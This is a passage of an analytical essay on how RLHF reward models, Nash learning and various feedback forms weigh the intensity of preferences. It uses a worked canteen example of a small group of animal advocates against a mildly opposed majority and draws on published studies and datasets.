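| Advocates' gap | How often an advocate picks A | A's share of all comparisons | A's score minus B's | Sum of utilities, A minus B |
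|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 40.2% | −0.40 | −40 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 41.3% | −0.35 | −35 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 42.8% | −0.29 | −25 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 43.8% | −0.25 | −5 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 44.0% | −0.24 | +35 |
| 80 | 100% | 44.0% | −0.24 | +755 |

Most of the effect comes from the first two or three units of intensity. Increasing intensity from 8 to 80 adds 720 units to the sum of utilities but raises A's score by only about 0.0001, because an advocate who already picks A 2,999 times out of 3,000 can hardly pick it more often.

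We can also work out how much each person's gap counts. Near zero, the curve rises by about 25 percentage points per unit. A colleague's half unit moves her 12.2 points from an even split, close to the 12.5 points that slope would give. At the same slope, an advocate's 8 units would move her 200 points, but nobody can move more than 50, so her 8 units count as about 2. In total, the advocates' 80 units count as about 20 and their colleagues' 45 count as about 44, so B wins.

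Under the reward model, each advocate offsets about four colleagues, compared with one under majority rule and sixteen under the sum of utilities. Each advocate must offset nine for A to win, so the reward model takes some account of intensity, but not enough to pick A in this office. With the gaps fixed at 8 and 0.5, it would need twenty advocates among the hundred people to pick A. The sum of utilities would need six, and majority rule would need 51 if nobody votes by mistake.

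### The majority's mistakes

The advocates' side of the calculation is close to its limit, so the result depends mostly on how the ninety choose.

| How the ninety choose | A's share of all comparisons | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| At random, because they are indifferent | 55.0% | +0.20 |
| With a lean of 0.1 towards B | 52.7% | +0.11 |
| With a lean of 0.22 | 50.0% | 0 |
| With a lean of 0.5 | 44.0% | −0.24 |
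| With a lean of 0.89 | 36.2% | −0.57 |
| Always for B, however slight the lean | 10.0% | −2.20 |

The reward model ranks B above A once the majority's lean toward B exceeds 0.22 units, but B has the higher total utility only once that lean exceeds 0.89. Between these thresholds, as in the running case, the reward model picks B even though A has the higher total utility. The advocates can't change this result by caring more, because even an infinite utility gap between A and B for them would raise the lower threshold only from 0.2230 to 0.2231.

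In the last row, the ninety care no more than before but make no mistakes, so A gets only the advocates' 10%. A Bradley-Terry reward model therefore responds to inconsistency in people's choices, and it reflects intensity only to the extent that people who care less choose less consistently.

Consistent choices are doubtful evidence of strong preferences. Somebody who slightly prefers tea to coffee may order tea every day for thirty years. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this would count as a very strong preference, when it may only mean that tea and coffee are easy to tell apart. Likewise, a rater who sees omelettes on one menu and bean stew on another might pick the omelettes every time without caring much. People are more likely to be inconsistent when the options are hard to compare, such as two long essays on the same subject.

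The result also depends on how careful the raters are. Suppose they are all in a hurry, which shrinks everyone's effective gap to a tenth: 0.8 for each advocate and 0.05 for each colleague. An advocate still cares 16 times as much as a colleague, but now A wins 50.8% of comparisons and the reward model gives A the higher score. If the raters are instead so careful that the gaps grow to 80 and 5, A's share falls to 10.6%. A developer who pays for better raters would therefore get something closer to a head count, because the majority's mistakes, which developers usually regard as a nuisance, are the only evidence here that most people barely mind.

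### More than two menus

An assistant can write many menus, and a reward model has to score them all. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that in this case the model ranks responses by the Borda rule, meaning by how often each is preferred to another response drawn at random.

The proof is short. Suppose that the developer has unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn responses and can give each response any score. If a response wins more often than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit. If it wins less often, lowering the score does. At the best fit, every response's predicted share of wins therefore equals its actual share, which is its Borda score:

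Borda score of y = the average, over rivals z, of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

Here r is the fitted score. If we count a response as tying with itself, the right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. So one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation at the centre of this proof to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. AI developers usually use the Borda rule without choosing it. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training objectives implement the rule even when developers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

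The Borda rule tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others reject, which may help the advocates if somebody offers a compromise. Suppose a third menu keeps the usual dishes but uses eggs from better-treated hens. An advocate likes A 8 units more than B and the third menu 6 units more than B, while a colleague likes the third menu only 0.1 units less than B. The third menu beats B in 52.7% of comparisons and A in 55.1%, so it gets the highest score. It also has the highest total utility, at 96 units, compared with 80 for A and 45 for B. The reward model's scores reflect little of what the advocates would gain from a better menu, so their best hope is a menu that the majority likes almost as much as B.

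Halpern and colleagues mention the common complaint that the Borda rule rewards blandness, because a compromise that nobody minds can beat a distinctive answer that many people love. This would matter more for writing poetry than for planning canteen menus.

A drawback is that adding near-copies of one response can change which of two others wins. Suppose the third menu is instead B served cold. The advocates dislike both equally because the eggs are the same, while their colleagues like the cold menu 5 units less than A and 5.5 less than B. With one cold menu, B wins with a Borda score of 75.3% to A's 71.7%. With three nearly identical cold menus, A wins with 85.5% to B's 85.0%.

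This happens because the ninety in the majority almost always reject a cold lunch, whether the alternative is A (99.3% of the time) or B (99.6%), so these comparisons barely reflect their half-unit lean towards B. The advocates' preference still shows, because they always choose A over a cold lunch but choose B over it only half the time. Each extra cold menu adds more of these comparisons.

In this example, the menu with the higher total utility happens to win, but nothing ensures that. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies are common in AI training, since a language model can phrase one answer in many ways. Their remedy gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. If the three cold menus counted as one, B would win again. Somebody still has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-copies.

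Before fitting a reward model, developers often ask several raters about each pair of responses and keep only the majority's answer, treating the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this. Each pair then has one winner, so a response's share of wins is the share of its rivals that it beats by majority. Ranking responses by this share is Copeland's rule. In the canteen example, B beats both A and the cold menu, so it wins no matter how many cold menus there are.

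Copeland's rule avoids the problem with the copies, but relabelling the comparisons with the majority's answer discards the mistakes that showed how little most people cared. If a developer polled the whole office and kept only the majority's answer, A's share would usually drop from 44% to zero. Smaller panels also lose some of this information. With five raters drawn at random from a large population with the same split, the majority would pick A 39% of the time, and the score gap would grow from 0.24 to 0.46.

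Real reward models can also depart from the Borda result. A neural network can't set each response's score independently, because the same parameters have to score every response to every prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model restricted in this way can rank one response above another that every rater prefers. The fitting procedure fits all the comparisons at once, and may fit badly the ones that have little effect on the overall fit. If only a few of a developer's comparisons concern hens, the scores of the two menus could depend largely on what raters thought of unrelated responses.

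### How training widens a small gap

A score difference of 0.24 sounds harmless, but the reinforcement learning that follows can magnify it. If this training works perfectly, the chance that the language model writes a response is proportional to

(its chance before training) × e^(t × r),

where r is the response's score and t is the tilt strength, which is higher when the penalty for drifting is weaker. Suppose the model starts out writing the two menus equally often.

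| Tilt strength | How often the trained model writes A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.8% |

If the assistant starts from an even split between the two menus, a tilt strength of 1 makes it write the animal-friendly menu as often as a randomly drawn rater would pick it. At 10, it has nearly stopped writing that menu. Many models probably write it less than half the time to begin with, given the evidence that they already lean towards ignoring farmed animals. If a model wrote the animal-friendly menu only 10% of the time before training, a tilt strength of 10 would reduce that to 1%.

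Training magnifies a lead in either direction. If the ninety were indifferent, A would score 0.20 above B, and the same training from an even start would produce a model that writes A 88% of the time. A's share therefore falls from 88% to 8% when each of the ninety picks the animal-friendly menu 38 times in 100 instead of 50. If the developer could train on the true average gap of 0.35 in A's favour, A's share would be 97%.

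Halpern and colleagues use "preference collapse" to describe a model narrowing to a few high-scoring answers and amplifying majority views in the process. For the advocates, the fact that they lost in the reward model matters more than the margin. A weaker tilt toward high-scoring answers would let the model give A more often, but it would also weaken the training's other intended effects, such as making the assistant more accurate.

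Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model to fit the raters' choices directly. Gölz and colleagues show that in their setting this produces the same model as RLHF, so it handles intensity no better.

### How much can be lost?

The canteen is one invented case, and the loss could be larger or smaller in others. Gölz and colleagues measure the worst case with a version of the distortion measure that Flanigan and colleagues apply to voting. They divide the highest average utility any model could achieve by the average utility of the model a method produces, and the method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always produces a model with the highest achievable average utility.

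They give every option a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and multiply the gaps between utilities by a number β before applying the logistic function. So β is the largest gap anyone can have in the canteen example's units. If the advocates have that gap, β is 8. Picking B then gives the office 45 units when it could have had 80, which is 1.78 times as much.

To find a worse case, Gölz and colleagues construct a population that compares many options, including one special option. A small minority gives the special option a utility of 1 and all the others 0. Everyone else gives the special option 0 and all the others the same tiny utility. The minority is just large enough that the special option wins exactly half of its comparisons.

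In canteen terms, suppose there are a hundred menus, A and 99 others that everyone values as much as they value B. If about 197 people in a thousand are advocates, A ties with each of the other menus. The others also tie with one another, because nobody prefers any of them. The developer therefore sees a hundred menus that all split the raters evenly. A's average utility is 3.9 times that of any other menu, but if each rater makes only one comparison, no method can do better than guessing which menu some people care about, even with unlimited raters.

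The ratio rises a little further if the majority's gap shrinks towards zero and the minority shrinks with it. In the limit it is

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The formula measures how far the logistic curve falls below a straight line. If the curve kept the slope it has at zero, a gap of β would move a person's choices β/4 away from an even split. It actually moves them by σ(β) − 1/2, which is never more than a half. Dividing the first number by the second gives the formula, which comes to about 2.5 when β is 5, 4.0 when β is 8 and 5.0 when β is 10. The fourfold loss at a β of 8 matches the earlier example, in which an advocate's 8 units had the effect of 2.

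An office can get close to this limit with only the original two menus. With 19 advocates, A totals 152 units and B totals 40.5. The reward model still picks B, so the office gets less than a third of the units it would have had with A.

These results are in one respect more hopeful than those for rules that use only rankings, whose distortion can be unbounded. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, people with very weak preferences choose inconsistently. That inconsistency reveals how weak their preferences are, which bounds the loss.

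### Nash learning from human feedback

RLHF can do worse than this limit. The main alternative that Gölz and colleagues study is Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores. The developer looks for a model whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against any other model's responses. Without a penalty for drifting, this amounts to a maximal lottery, the rule that Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend.

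| β | Distortion of Nash learning | Distortion of RLHF, at least | Distortion of RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 25.0 |

These values follow from the formulas that Gölz and colleagues prove for training without a penalty. The distortion of Nash learning equals the limit, so no method can guarantee lower distortion from one comparison per rater. Nash learning does better than RLHF because its choice wins or ties in direct comparison with the best option, so the curve can account for only one factor of the loss. RLHF scores both its own choice and the best option by how they do against third options, so that factor enters its guarantee twice.

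Nash learning's advantage over RLHF grows when a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. Its guarantee stays the same, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example that is easy to adapt to an office of 300 people with one advocate. As before, she prefers A to the usual menu by 8 units. The other 299 each prefer the usual menu by 1 unit.

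A third menu, a lavish restaurant one, is liked by the 299 8 units more than A and by the advocate no more than the usual one. The model almost never writes this menu, and the penalty keeps it from learning to. But the menu appears in almost all of the raters' comparisons, about 3,000 times as often as either of the other menus.

The 299 nearly always choose the restaurant menu, so their preference between the other two hardly shows in their choices. A wins about 37 in 10,000 of its comparisons with the restaurant menu, mostly because of the advocate, while the usual menu wins about 26 in 10,000, so A gets the higher score. Since the model can't move towards the restaurant menu, it moves to A, which is worth 8 units to one person, and gives up a menu worth 299 units to everyone else, about 37 times as much.

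This time the intense minority wins when it shouldn't. Saturation hides any difference that falls on the flat part of the curve, whether the preference belongs to a minority or a majority, and here it hides the majority's. The example depends on raters comparing menus that the model hardly ever writes. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the same model that training starts from, which seems a more natural way to collect them. They also show that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded for any β if developers choose which responses to pair instead of drawing each one independently.

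None of this would have helped the ten advocates in the running case, where Nash learning without a penalty also picks B. This is consistent with its guarantee, since the office's ratio of 1.78 is well below the 4.0 permitted when β is 8. Gölz and colleagues suggest that raters might pick the worst possible response over the best about 1% of the time, which implies a β of about 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34. They call this quite reasonable for a worst case, and it is, but a method with that distortion can still choose a response with less than half the utility of the best one.

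Distortion is also a rather fragile measure of the loss, because a ratio depends on where zero is. The figure of 1.78 comes from assuming that each person gets nothing from the menu they like less. If everyone also got 10 units from having any lunch, the totals would be 1,080 and 1,045, and the ratio would fall to 1.03, even though the office would still lose 35 units.

More importantly, all these figures are worst cases under an assumed model of how people choose. They don't show that real AI systems lose half or three-quarters of the utility they could provide, and nobody can check whether they do without knowing people's utilities. If raters consistently follow even their slightest preferences, like the tea drinker, these limits on the loss no longer hold. But actual losses may be much smaller than the limits, since most prompts probably don't set an intense minority against a mild majority.

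### When each rater gives several labels

The hundred-menu example depends on each rater making only one comparison. If raters make more, a developer can look for patterns within each person's answers. Suppose everyone in the running case compares the two menus twice, with independent answers. About 22.8% of people would pick A both times, but only 19.3% would if all hundred people instead preferred B by 0.24 units. A developer could therefore tell these two offices apart with two comparisons per person, but not with one.

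Halpern and colleagues cite research showing that two comparisons per rater are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is, under certain assumptions about how people's preferences relate to the features of the responses. A developer could then combine their preferences in whichever way seemed best.

Without such assumptions, saturation is a problem again. The sum of utilities favours A only if each advocate's gap is more than 4.5, but 22.5% of people would pick A twice with a gap of 4, and 22.7% would with a gap of 5. To detect that difference, a developer would need an enormous number of raters and would have to assume that the logistic curve is accurate to a fraction of a percentage point.

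The method that combines the labels has to change as well. Gölz and colleagues show that extra labels don't improve the worst case for any rule that is unlikely to pick an option that loses to every other option head to head. RLHF and Nash learning are both such rules. In the running case, A is such an option, so a method that takes full account of intensity must sometimes pick a response that loses every head-to-head contest.

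Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many times each rater must compare the same pair of options for the options to be ranked by average utility. They prove that this number grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options, and that with fewer repeats no method works reliably, however many raters there are. This growth is slow, since making Δ ten times smaller only adds a fixed number of repeats.

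If a rater picks A in W out of d comparisons, one of their methods estimates her gap as H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k and H(0) is zero. In the canteen example, an advocate who picks A five times out of five gets an estimate of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.3. Her true gap is 8, but we would also expect five straight choices from somebody with a gap of 4. The estimate rises slowly as she keeps picking A. The colleagues' estimates soon settle close to their true gap of 0.5, for a total of 45, so the ten advocates' estimates must average more than 4.5 to outweigh them. On average, they reach that level only when everyone has compared the same two menus 51 times.

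Other methods might need fewer repeats, and one of Aiyer and Shao's varies the number at random, so that a few raters answer many times and most answer only a few. But all of them assume that each answer is independent of the rater's earlier ones. Somebody who has compared the same two menus fifty times will probably remember which one she likes. Gölz and colleagues allow for a rater who gives the same answer every time, and repeating the question to her would reveal nothing new.

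Few developers could collect data like this anyway. Aiyer and Shao point to LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from different AI models. By January 2024 it had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user.

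## Can human feedback be collected so that intensity is recorded?

A developer could ask people how strong their preference is, or at least let them say that they don't have one. The usual form asks only which of two responses is better, so it records neither strength nor indifference. Asking people the same question many times can also reveal how much they care, but it is slower.

Some feedback forms let raters record how much better one response is than another. MultiPref, a public dataset used for the experiments in *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), records whether each preference is slight or clear. In the canteen example, the ten advocates would mark A as clearly better, and the other ninety would mark their pick as slightly better. The winner then depends on how many "slightly" answers the developer counts as equal to one "clearly".

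If the ninety choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, about 56 pick B and 34 pick A, so B leads by 22 slight preferences. The ten clear preferences outweigh that lead if each counts for more than 2.2 slight ones. If none of the ninety picks A by mistake, each clear preference has to count for more than 9. The developer can't determine from the form which weight to use. A two-step scale also saturates, because somebody with a gap of 3 and somebody with a gap of 80 will both tick "clearly".

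Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are harder still to interpret, because a missing click could mean that the user was satisfied, indifferent or busy.

### What a "no preference" button would do

Suppose the form offers a third answer, "no preference". A standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person picks a response only if it seems better by more than a threshold τ. She picks A with probability σ(u(A) − u(B) − τ), picks B with probability σ(u(B) − u(A) − τ), and otherwise reports no preference. The table shows what a hundred people in the office would answer on average. Its last column gives the fitted score gap if the developer drops the "no preference" answers.

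| Threshold | Pick A | Pick B | No preference | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forced choice) | 44.0 | 56.0 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 26.4 | 34.0 | 39.6 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 16.4 | 66.8 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 12.6 | 6.8 | 80.6 | +0.61 |

Raters need the right instructions as well as the button. With a threshold of 1, forty people say they have no preference, but B keeps its lead among the rest. A takes the lead only when the threshold reaches about 2. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, suggest telling raters to call two responses a tie unless one is significantly better, but warn that this would work only for a narrow set of problems, such as those where a response either succeeds or fails.

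One advantage of the button over relying on people's mistakes is that it still works if the ninety, like the tea drinker, always pick B when forced to choose. With a threshold above 0.5, all ninety will press the button, and A wins by ten votes to none.

Letting people answer "no preference" could also give the advocates too much weight. In an office with only five advocates, A is worth 40 units in total to them and B is worth 47.5 to the other ninety-five people, so the sum favours B. But if all ninety-five say they have no preference, A wins by five votes to nil, because each person's loss is too small to mention and the form doesn't add up these losses.

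The developer also has to decide how to handle the ties. With a threshold of 3, dropping them puts A 0.61 ahead, while counting each tie as half a win for both menus puts A only 0.12 ahead. At a tilt strength of 10, starting from an even split, the model that drops ties would write the animal-friendly menu 99.8% of the time, and the model that counts them would write it 76% of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues discard ties, though they note that ties could serve as evidence of small differences.

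A "skip" button works in the same way only if people use it when they don't care. If everybody skips one question in five because they are tired, A's share of the remaining answers is still 44%.

### Asking the public for rules

Developers have also asked members of the public how AI systems should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to propose rules and to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 per statement, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe how they used this input to align a language model.

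People who don't mind either way can stay out of the vote by passing, which is equivalent to saying "no preference". A vote on a general rule may also favor the advocates more than a vote on lunch would. Large majorities say they oppose battery cages when the question doesn't mention cost, and a proposed rule such as "show concern for animals" doesn't mention it either.

Even so, none of the 75 principles from the exercise mentions animals, and neither do the 58 that Anthropic had written for itself. Some of the public's principles are explicitly about people, such as one that favours whatever contributes most to "the good of humans". The closest to a principle about animals is one against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Some participants may have proposed a rule about animals, but Anthropic's document includes only the final principles, not the 1,127 statements.

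A written principle can settle the canteen's menu whatever raters prefer. In constitutional AI, a language model does the judging, so one sentence about farmed animals could make A win every time. Under the 2023 lists, the outcome would depend on whether the model classes keeping a hen in a cage as cruel. It might well not, since models often rate devaluing animals as acceptable. The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, can have a similar effect, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a framework for training, evaluation and governance.

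Principles don't solve the problem of intensity, because somebody has to decide which ones to adopt. When OpenAI asked the public about its Model Spec, it concentrated on preferences that people shared. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 participants in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

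A search for shared preferences will tend to miss a small group that cares a great deal. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements among participants are important and leaves them to future research. It also notes that participants judged behaviours in isolation and did not weigh one principle against another. Such comparisons would show what mattered most to them.

### Fourteen people on beef

The data OpenAI published from this exercise include a prompt about whether people should stop eating beef. Of the four responses, one weighs both sides, one defends personal choice, one stresses beef's place in many cultures, and the last says people should definitely stop, because cows are sentient and beef is avoidable.

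Fourteen people ranked these responses. None ranked the final response first, and twelve ranked it last or tied for last. Nine marked it unacceptable, including one who marked all four that way. Several objected that it told people what to do, so they may have disliked the lecturing more than the concern for cows. An advocate who wants an assistant to take animals seriously could easily dislike it too.

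The form also asked how important the question was. Of the nine people who found the answer unacceptable, one thought the question very important, six somewhat important and two not important. This majority looks milder than the word "unacceptable" suggests. But importance here meant how serious a wrong answer would be, which is different from how strongly a person prefers one answer to another.

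Participants ranked the responses twice, once for themselves and once for the world. This comes close to Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences. At least one participant ranked the responses differently each time, putting the answer against beef last for themselves and second for the world. A developer who wanted to exclude external preferences could use only the personal ranking, while one who wanted to include concern for animals would need the ranking for the world.

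Fourteen people are too few to show much about a minority. If one person in ten is an advocate, a panel of fourteen contains no advocates 23% of the time, and then even a well-designed form can't record how strongly advocates feel. Missing them matters more for a rule that uses intensity than for one that only counts votes, because a few people with strong preferences can account for most of the total.

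### Ratings from −10 to 10

The participants in OpenAI's exercise also rated criteria for a good response. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) compiles these ratings into a dataset covering 986 prompts. For each prompt, people saw six criteria, such as presenting arguments on both sides, and rated each from −10 to 10. The sign shows whether the participant wants the response to meet or avoid the criterion, and the size shows how strongly.

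One of their scoring methods is close to adding up utilities. A response earns points for every criterion it meets, and each criterion is worth its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Suppose the criterion is "takes the welfare of hens into account", and ten advocates rate it 8 while the other ninety people rate it −0.5. The average is +0.35, so the animal-friendly menu gains points. This is the same calculation as summing utilities, and it gives the same winner.

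It is also sensitive to rounding. If people can enter only whole numbers, each of the ninety has to round −0.5 to either −1 or 0. If they all choose −1, they outweigh the advocates by 90 to 80, and if they all choose 0, the advocates win by 80 to 0. Nobody's feelings about hens are precise enough to determine which number they should enter, even if they are trying to be honest.

Participants could also write their own criteria, which nobody else saw or could vote against. If an advocate writes "mention the hens" and rates it 10, that criterion is worth 10 points. A shared criterion that sixteen people rate at 5 is also worth 10, because the 5 is multiplied by the fourth root of 16, which is 2. The advocate therefore counts as much as sixteen people who each care half as much. She also has a reason to exaggerate, because her rating is accepted as reported.

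Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of the dataset, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt. The ratings help determine which criteria are kept, but all of those kept count equally. They say this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

In a follow-up study with 982 people and 140 of the prompts, participants preferred the higher-scoring response slightly more than 60% of the time for both versions. That is better than chance, and bigger differences in score predicted preferences more reliably. But the study tested which response people choose, so it doesn't show that an 8 from one person means as much as an 8 from another.

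No public dataset seems to measure how strongly people prefer one AI response to another when animals are at stake. CoVal may come closest, because it started from the same prompts as the 2025 exercise. If the question about beef was still included after the prompts were cleaned up, someone could look up its ratings, though they would come from a similarly small panel.

### Asking what a better answer is worth

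Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers need cardinal feedback, and they collected some. They first prove that no training method using only ordinal comparisons can always find the model the developer would most prefer.

The proof uses two models, each of which gives the better answer to one of two prompts. Two developers could agree about which answer is better in each case but disagree about which prompt matters more. One might care most about a medical question and the other about a poem. Their comparisons would be identical, so any method based on them would have to give both developers the same model, and one developer would have preferred the other model.

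Whitfill and Slocum say in a footnote that they want to satisfy one person, the developer, who has to make trade-offs between prompts. They are not trying to combine the preferences of different people, but the argument still works if we replace the prompts with people. A second office might have the same ten people preferring A, but with a gap of 1 for all hundred people. If everyone chooses consistently, both offices record 10 votes for A and 90 for B. The sum of utilities favours A in the first office and B in the second, so any method that uses only the votes gets one of them wrong.

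The Bradley-Terry model avoids this conclusion by inferring intensity from inconsistent choices. Whitfill and Slocum don't think that works. People will nearly always pick a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model treats both preferences as equally strong.

Their alternative is to ask labellers for their willingness to pay. A labeller sees two responses, picks the better one and states the most she would hypothetically pay to get it instead of the other. In some versions, she compares each improvement with a reference improvement assigned a value of 1. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made over 25,000 of these judgments and reported that each took about 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison.

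The developer then picks scores that minimise the sum, over all labels, of

(r(A) − r(B) − w)²,

where w is the amount a labeller would pay for A, or a negative amount if she prefers B. When several people judge the same pair, the best fit is their average. If the hundred people in the office stated their true gaps, the reward model would prefer the animal-friendly menu by 0.35 units, just as the office does on average. Changing the label and the fitting formula is therefore enough, in principle, to turn a reward model into a sum of utilities.

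Measuring intensity in money again favours the rich. Whitfill and Slocum put labellers on a common scale by dividing each labeller's values by the standard deviation of those values. This is harmless for a single person, but like other kinds of normalisation, it removes differences between people in overall intensity. If one labeller would pay ten times as much as another for every improvement, the two end up with identical labels.

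In the office with twenty questions, normalising by variance was enough to make B, the usual menu, win. So the method could record intensity well and still pick the usual menu because of a calculation that seems routine.

### How good are the stated values?

Whitfill and Slocum first checked whether the values were more than noise. They trained one model on the stated amounts and another on plain choices, then used both to predict amounts that neither had seen. The model trained on amounts had 56% lower error. This shows that the values follow a learnable pattern, but not that they measure how much people care, because a model trained on a person's numbers should predict more of her numbers better than a model that never saw any.

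Whitfill and Slocum checked agreement between labellers on a separate small set and found it was about 67%. They also paid bonuses for agreement. Such bonuses are commonly used to discourage careless work, but they are a bad way to find an intense minority, because an advocate who honestly put a high value on the animal-friendly menu would disagree with most of her colleagues and earn less.

The most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers put a number on how much they valued the improvements on each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 cases, training on the stated values favoured the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. This is good evidence that the values people state help to predict their trade-offs.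 However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the true advantage may be smaller.

They also trained a small language model on the real judgments in both ways.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on stated values |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
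| Same, weighted by importance as another AI model rated it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the responses differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where they differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on a set of hard prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The two models are right about equally often, but the second does better where more is at stake and worse on style, which is what we would hope for from data on intensity. The improvements are small and come without margins of error, and they depend heavily on the strength of the penalty for drifting. At one setting, both models favour the preferred response 34% of the time, and at another the second model leads by 65% to 50%. In a separate simulation, training on labels that gave the exact size of each improvement raised the average reward by 50%, but the numbers real people give are much less exact.

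These experiments don't test conflicts between people. If five labellers are drawn from a population in which one person in ten is an advocate, there is a 59% chance that none of the five is an advocate. Each training label also came from one person, so the developer would never see two people put different values on the same pair of menus.

### How much of this data is needed?

A developer may not have to collect a number for every comparison. Zhao and colleagues first show the limits of purely ordinal data. They treat a language model as a set of strategies learned in earlier training, and later training as choosing which strategy to use for each query. For any such model and any method that trains only on comparisons, even unlimited and error-free ones, there is some goal for which the result falls short of the best possible by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of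 the number of strategies.

Their "voters" are queries rather than people, so this happens even if every rater agrees. A strategy that is fairly good on every query but not the best on any of them tends to do badly in comparisons. Their example is a model going back to check its work. When they used an AI model to simulate a human rater on 50 questions, it usually chose a correct answer without the checking over a correct answer with it.

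Zhao and colleagues also doubt that inconsistent choices can reveal how strongly people hold their preferences. In another version of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of picking A is u(A)/(u(A) + u(B)), so choices depend on the ratio of the two utilities, not their difference. Someone who values two lunches at 9 and 1 then picks the better one 90% of the time, and so does someone who values them at 0.9 and 0.1. The first person has ten times as much at stake, but her choices look the same. A developer who wants to infer intensity from inconsistent choices therefore has to know exactly how the inconsistency arises.

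Even a little cardinal data, which records the intensity of preferences, helps a great deal. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that the loss can be kept below a fixed factor if the number of cardinal questions is proportional to the square of the logarithm of the number of options. Going from 100 options to 10,000 therefore only quadruples the number of questions. People could answer by rating how strong their preferences are or by flagging especially bad responses.

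Flags would be easy to add to the canteen's form. If the ten advocates flagged B as especially bad and nobody flagged A, the developer would learn that the minority's preference was stronger. But flags can also count against the advocates' side. On the question about beef, nine people in fourteen flagged the answer that took the animals' side.

### Guessing intensity from behaviour

Intensity might also show up in data that developers already have. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so a quick choice could be a sign of caring. But some people decide quickly whether or not they care much, so ResponseRank, a method that Kaufmann and colleagues propose, compares each person only with herself. It sorts a rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest, then trains the reward model so that faster choices tend to have larger score gaps between the options.

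In simulations with invented response times, this method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried three signs of intensity on MultiPref, which has labels from 227 crowdworkers and four annotations for each pair of responses. They tested the resulting reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

| Sign of a strong preference | Result on the benchmark |
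|---|---|
| The four annotators agree | 3.0 points better than Bradley-Terry |
| The rater calls the preference clear, not slight | 0.6 points better, which could easily be chance |
| The rater answers quickly | Performed poorly |

Response times may have failed as a measure of intensity because the raters also had to grade several qualities and explain their choices, which would hide how long the choice itself took. A simpler form might give better results. The weak result for stated intensity is more discouraging for anyone who hopes to just ask people how strongly they feel, although a two-step scale records little information.

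Agreement between annotators, the indicator of preference strength that worked best, would not help the advocates because it measures how one-sided the choices are, not how much anyone cares. Four people drawn at random from the office would all pick the same menu only about 14% of the time, so the method would usually treat the menu as a question on which preferences are weak, even though it may be the most important question of all to the ten advocates.

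Sorting each person's answers separately also discards differences in how strongly people feel, much as dividing by the standard deviation does. An advocate's strongest preference and a colleague's each go to the top of their own list, even if the advocate's is 16 times as strong. The benchmark can't detect this loss because it tests whether a reward model ranks responses correctly, not whether it treats a minority well.

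### Keeping the raters apart

A developer could record who gave each answer, sort people into groups and fit a separate reward model for each group. In the canteen example, the advocates' model would score A higher, while the other group's model would score B higher by about 0.5. The advocates' score gap would be hard to estimate. If no advocate ever picks B, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so the developer has to cap it, and the cap then determines how much the advocates appear to care.
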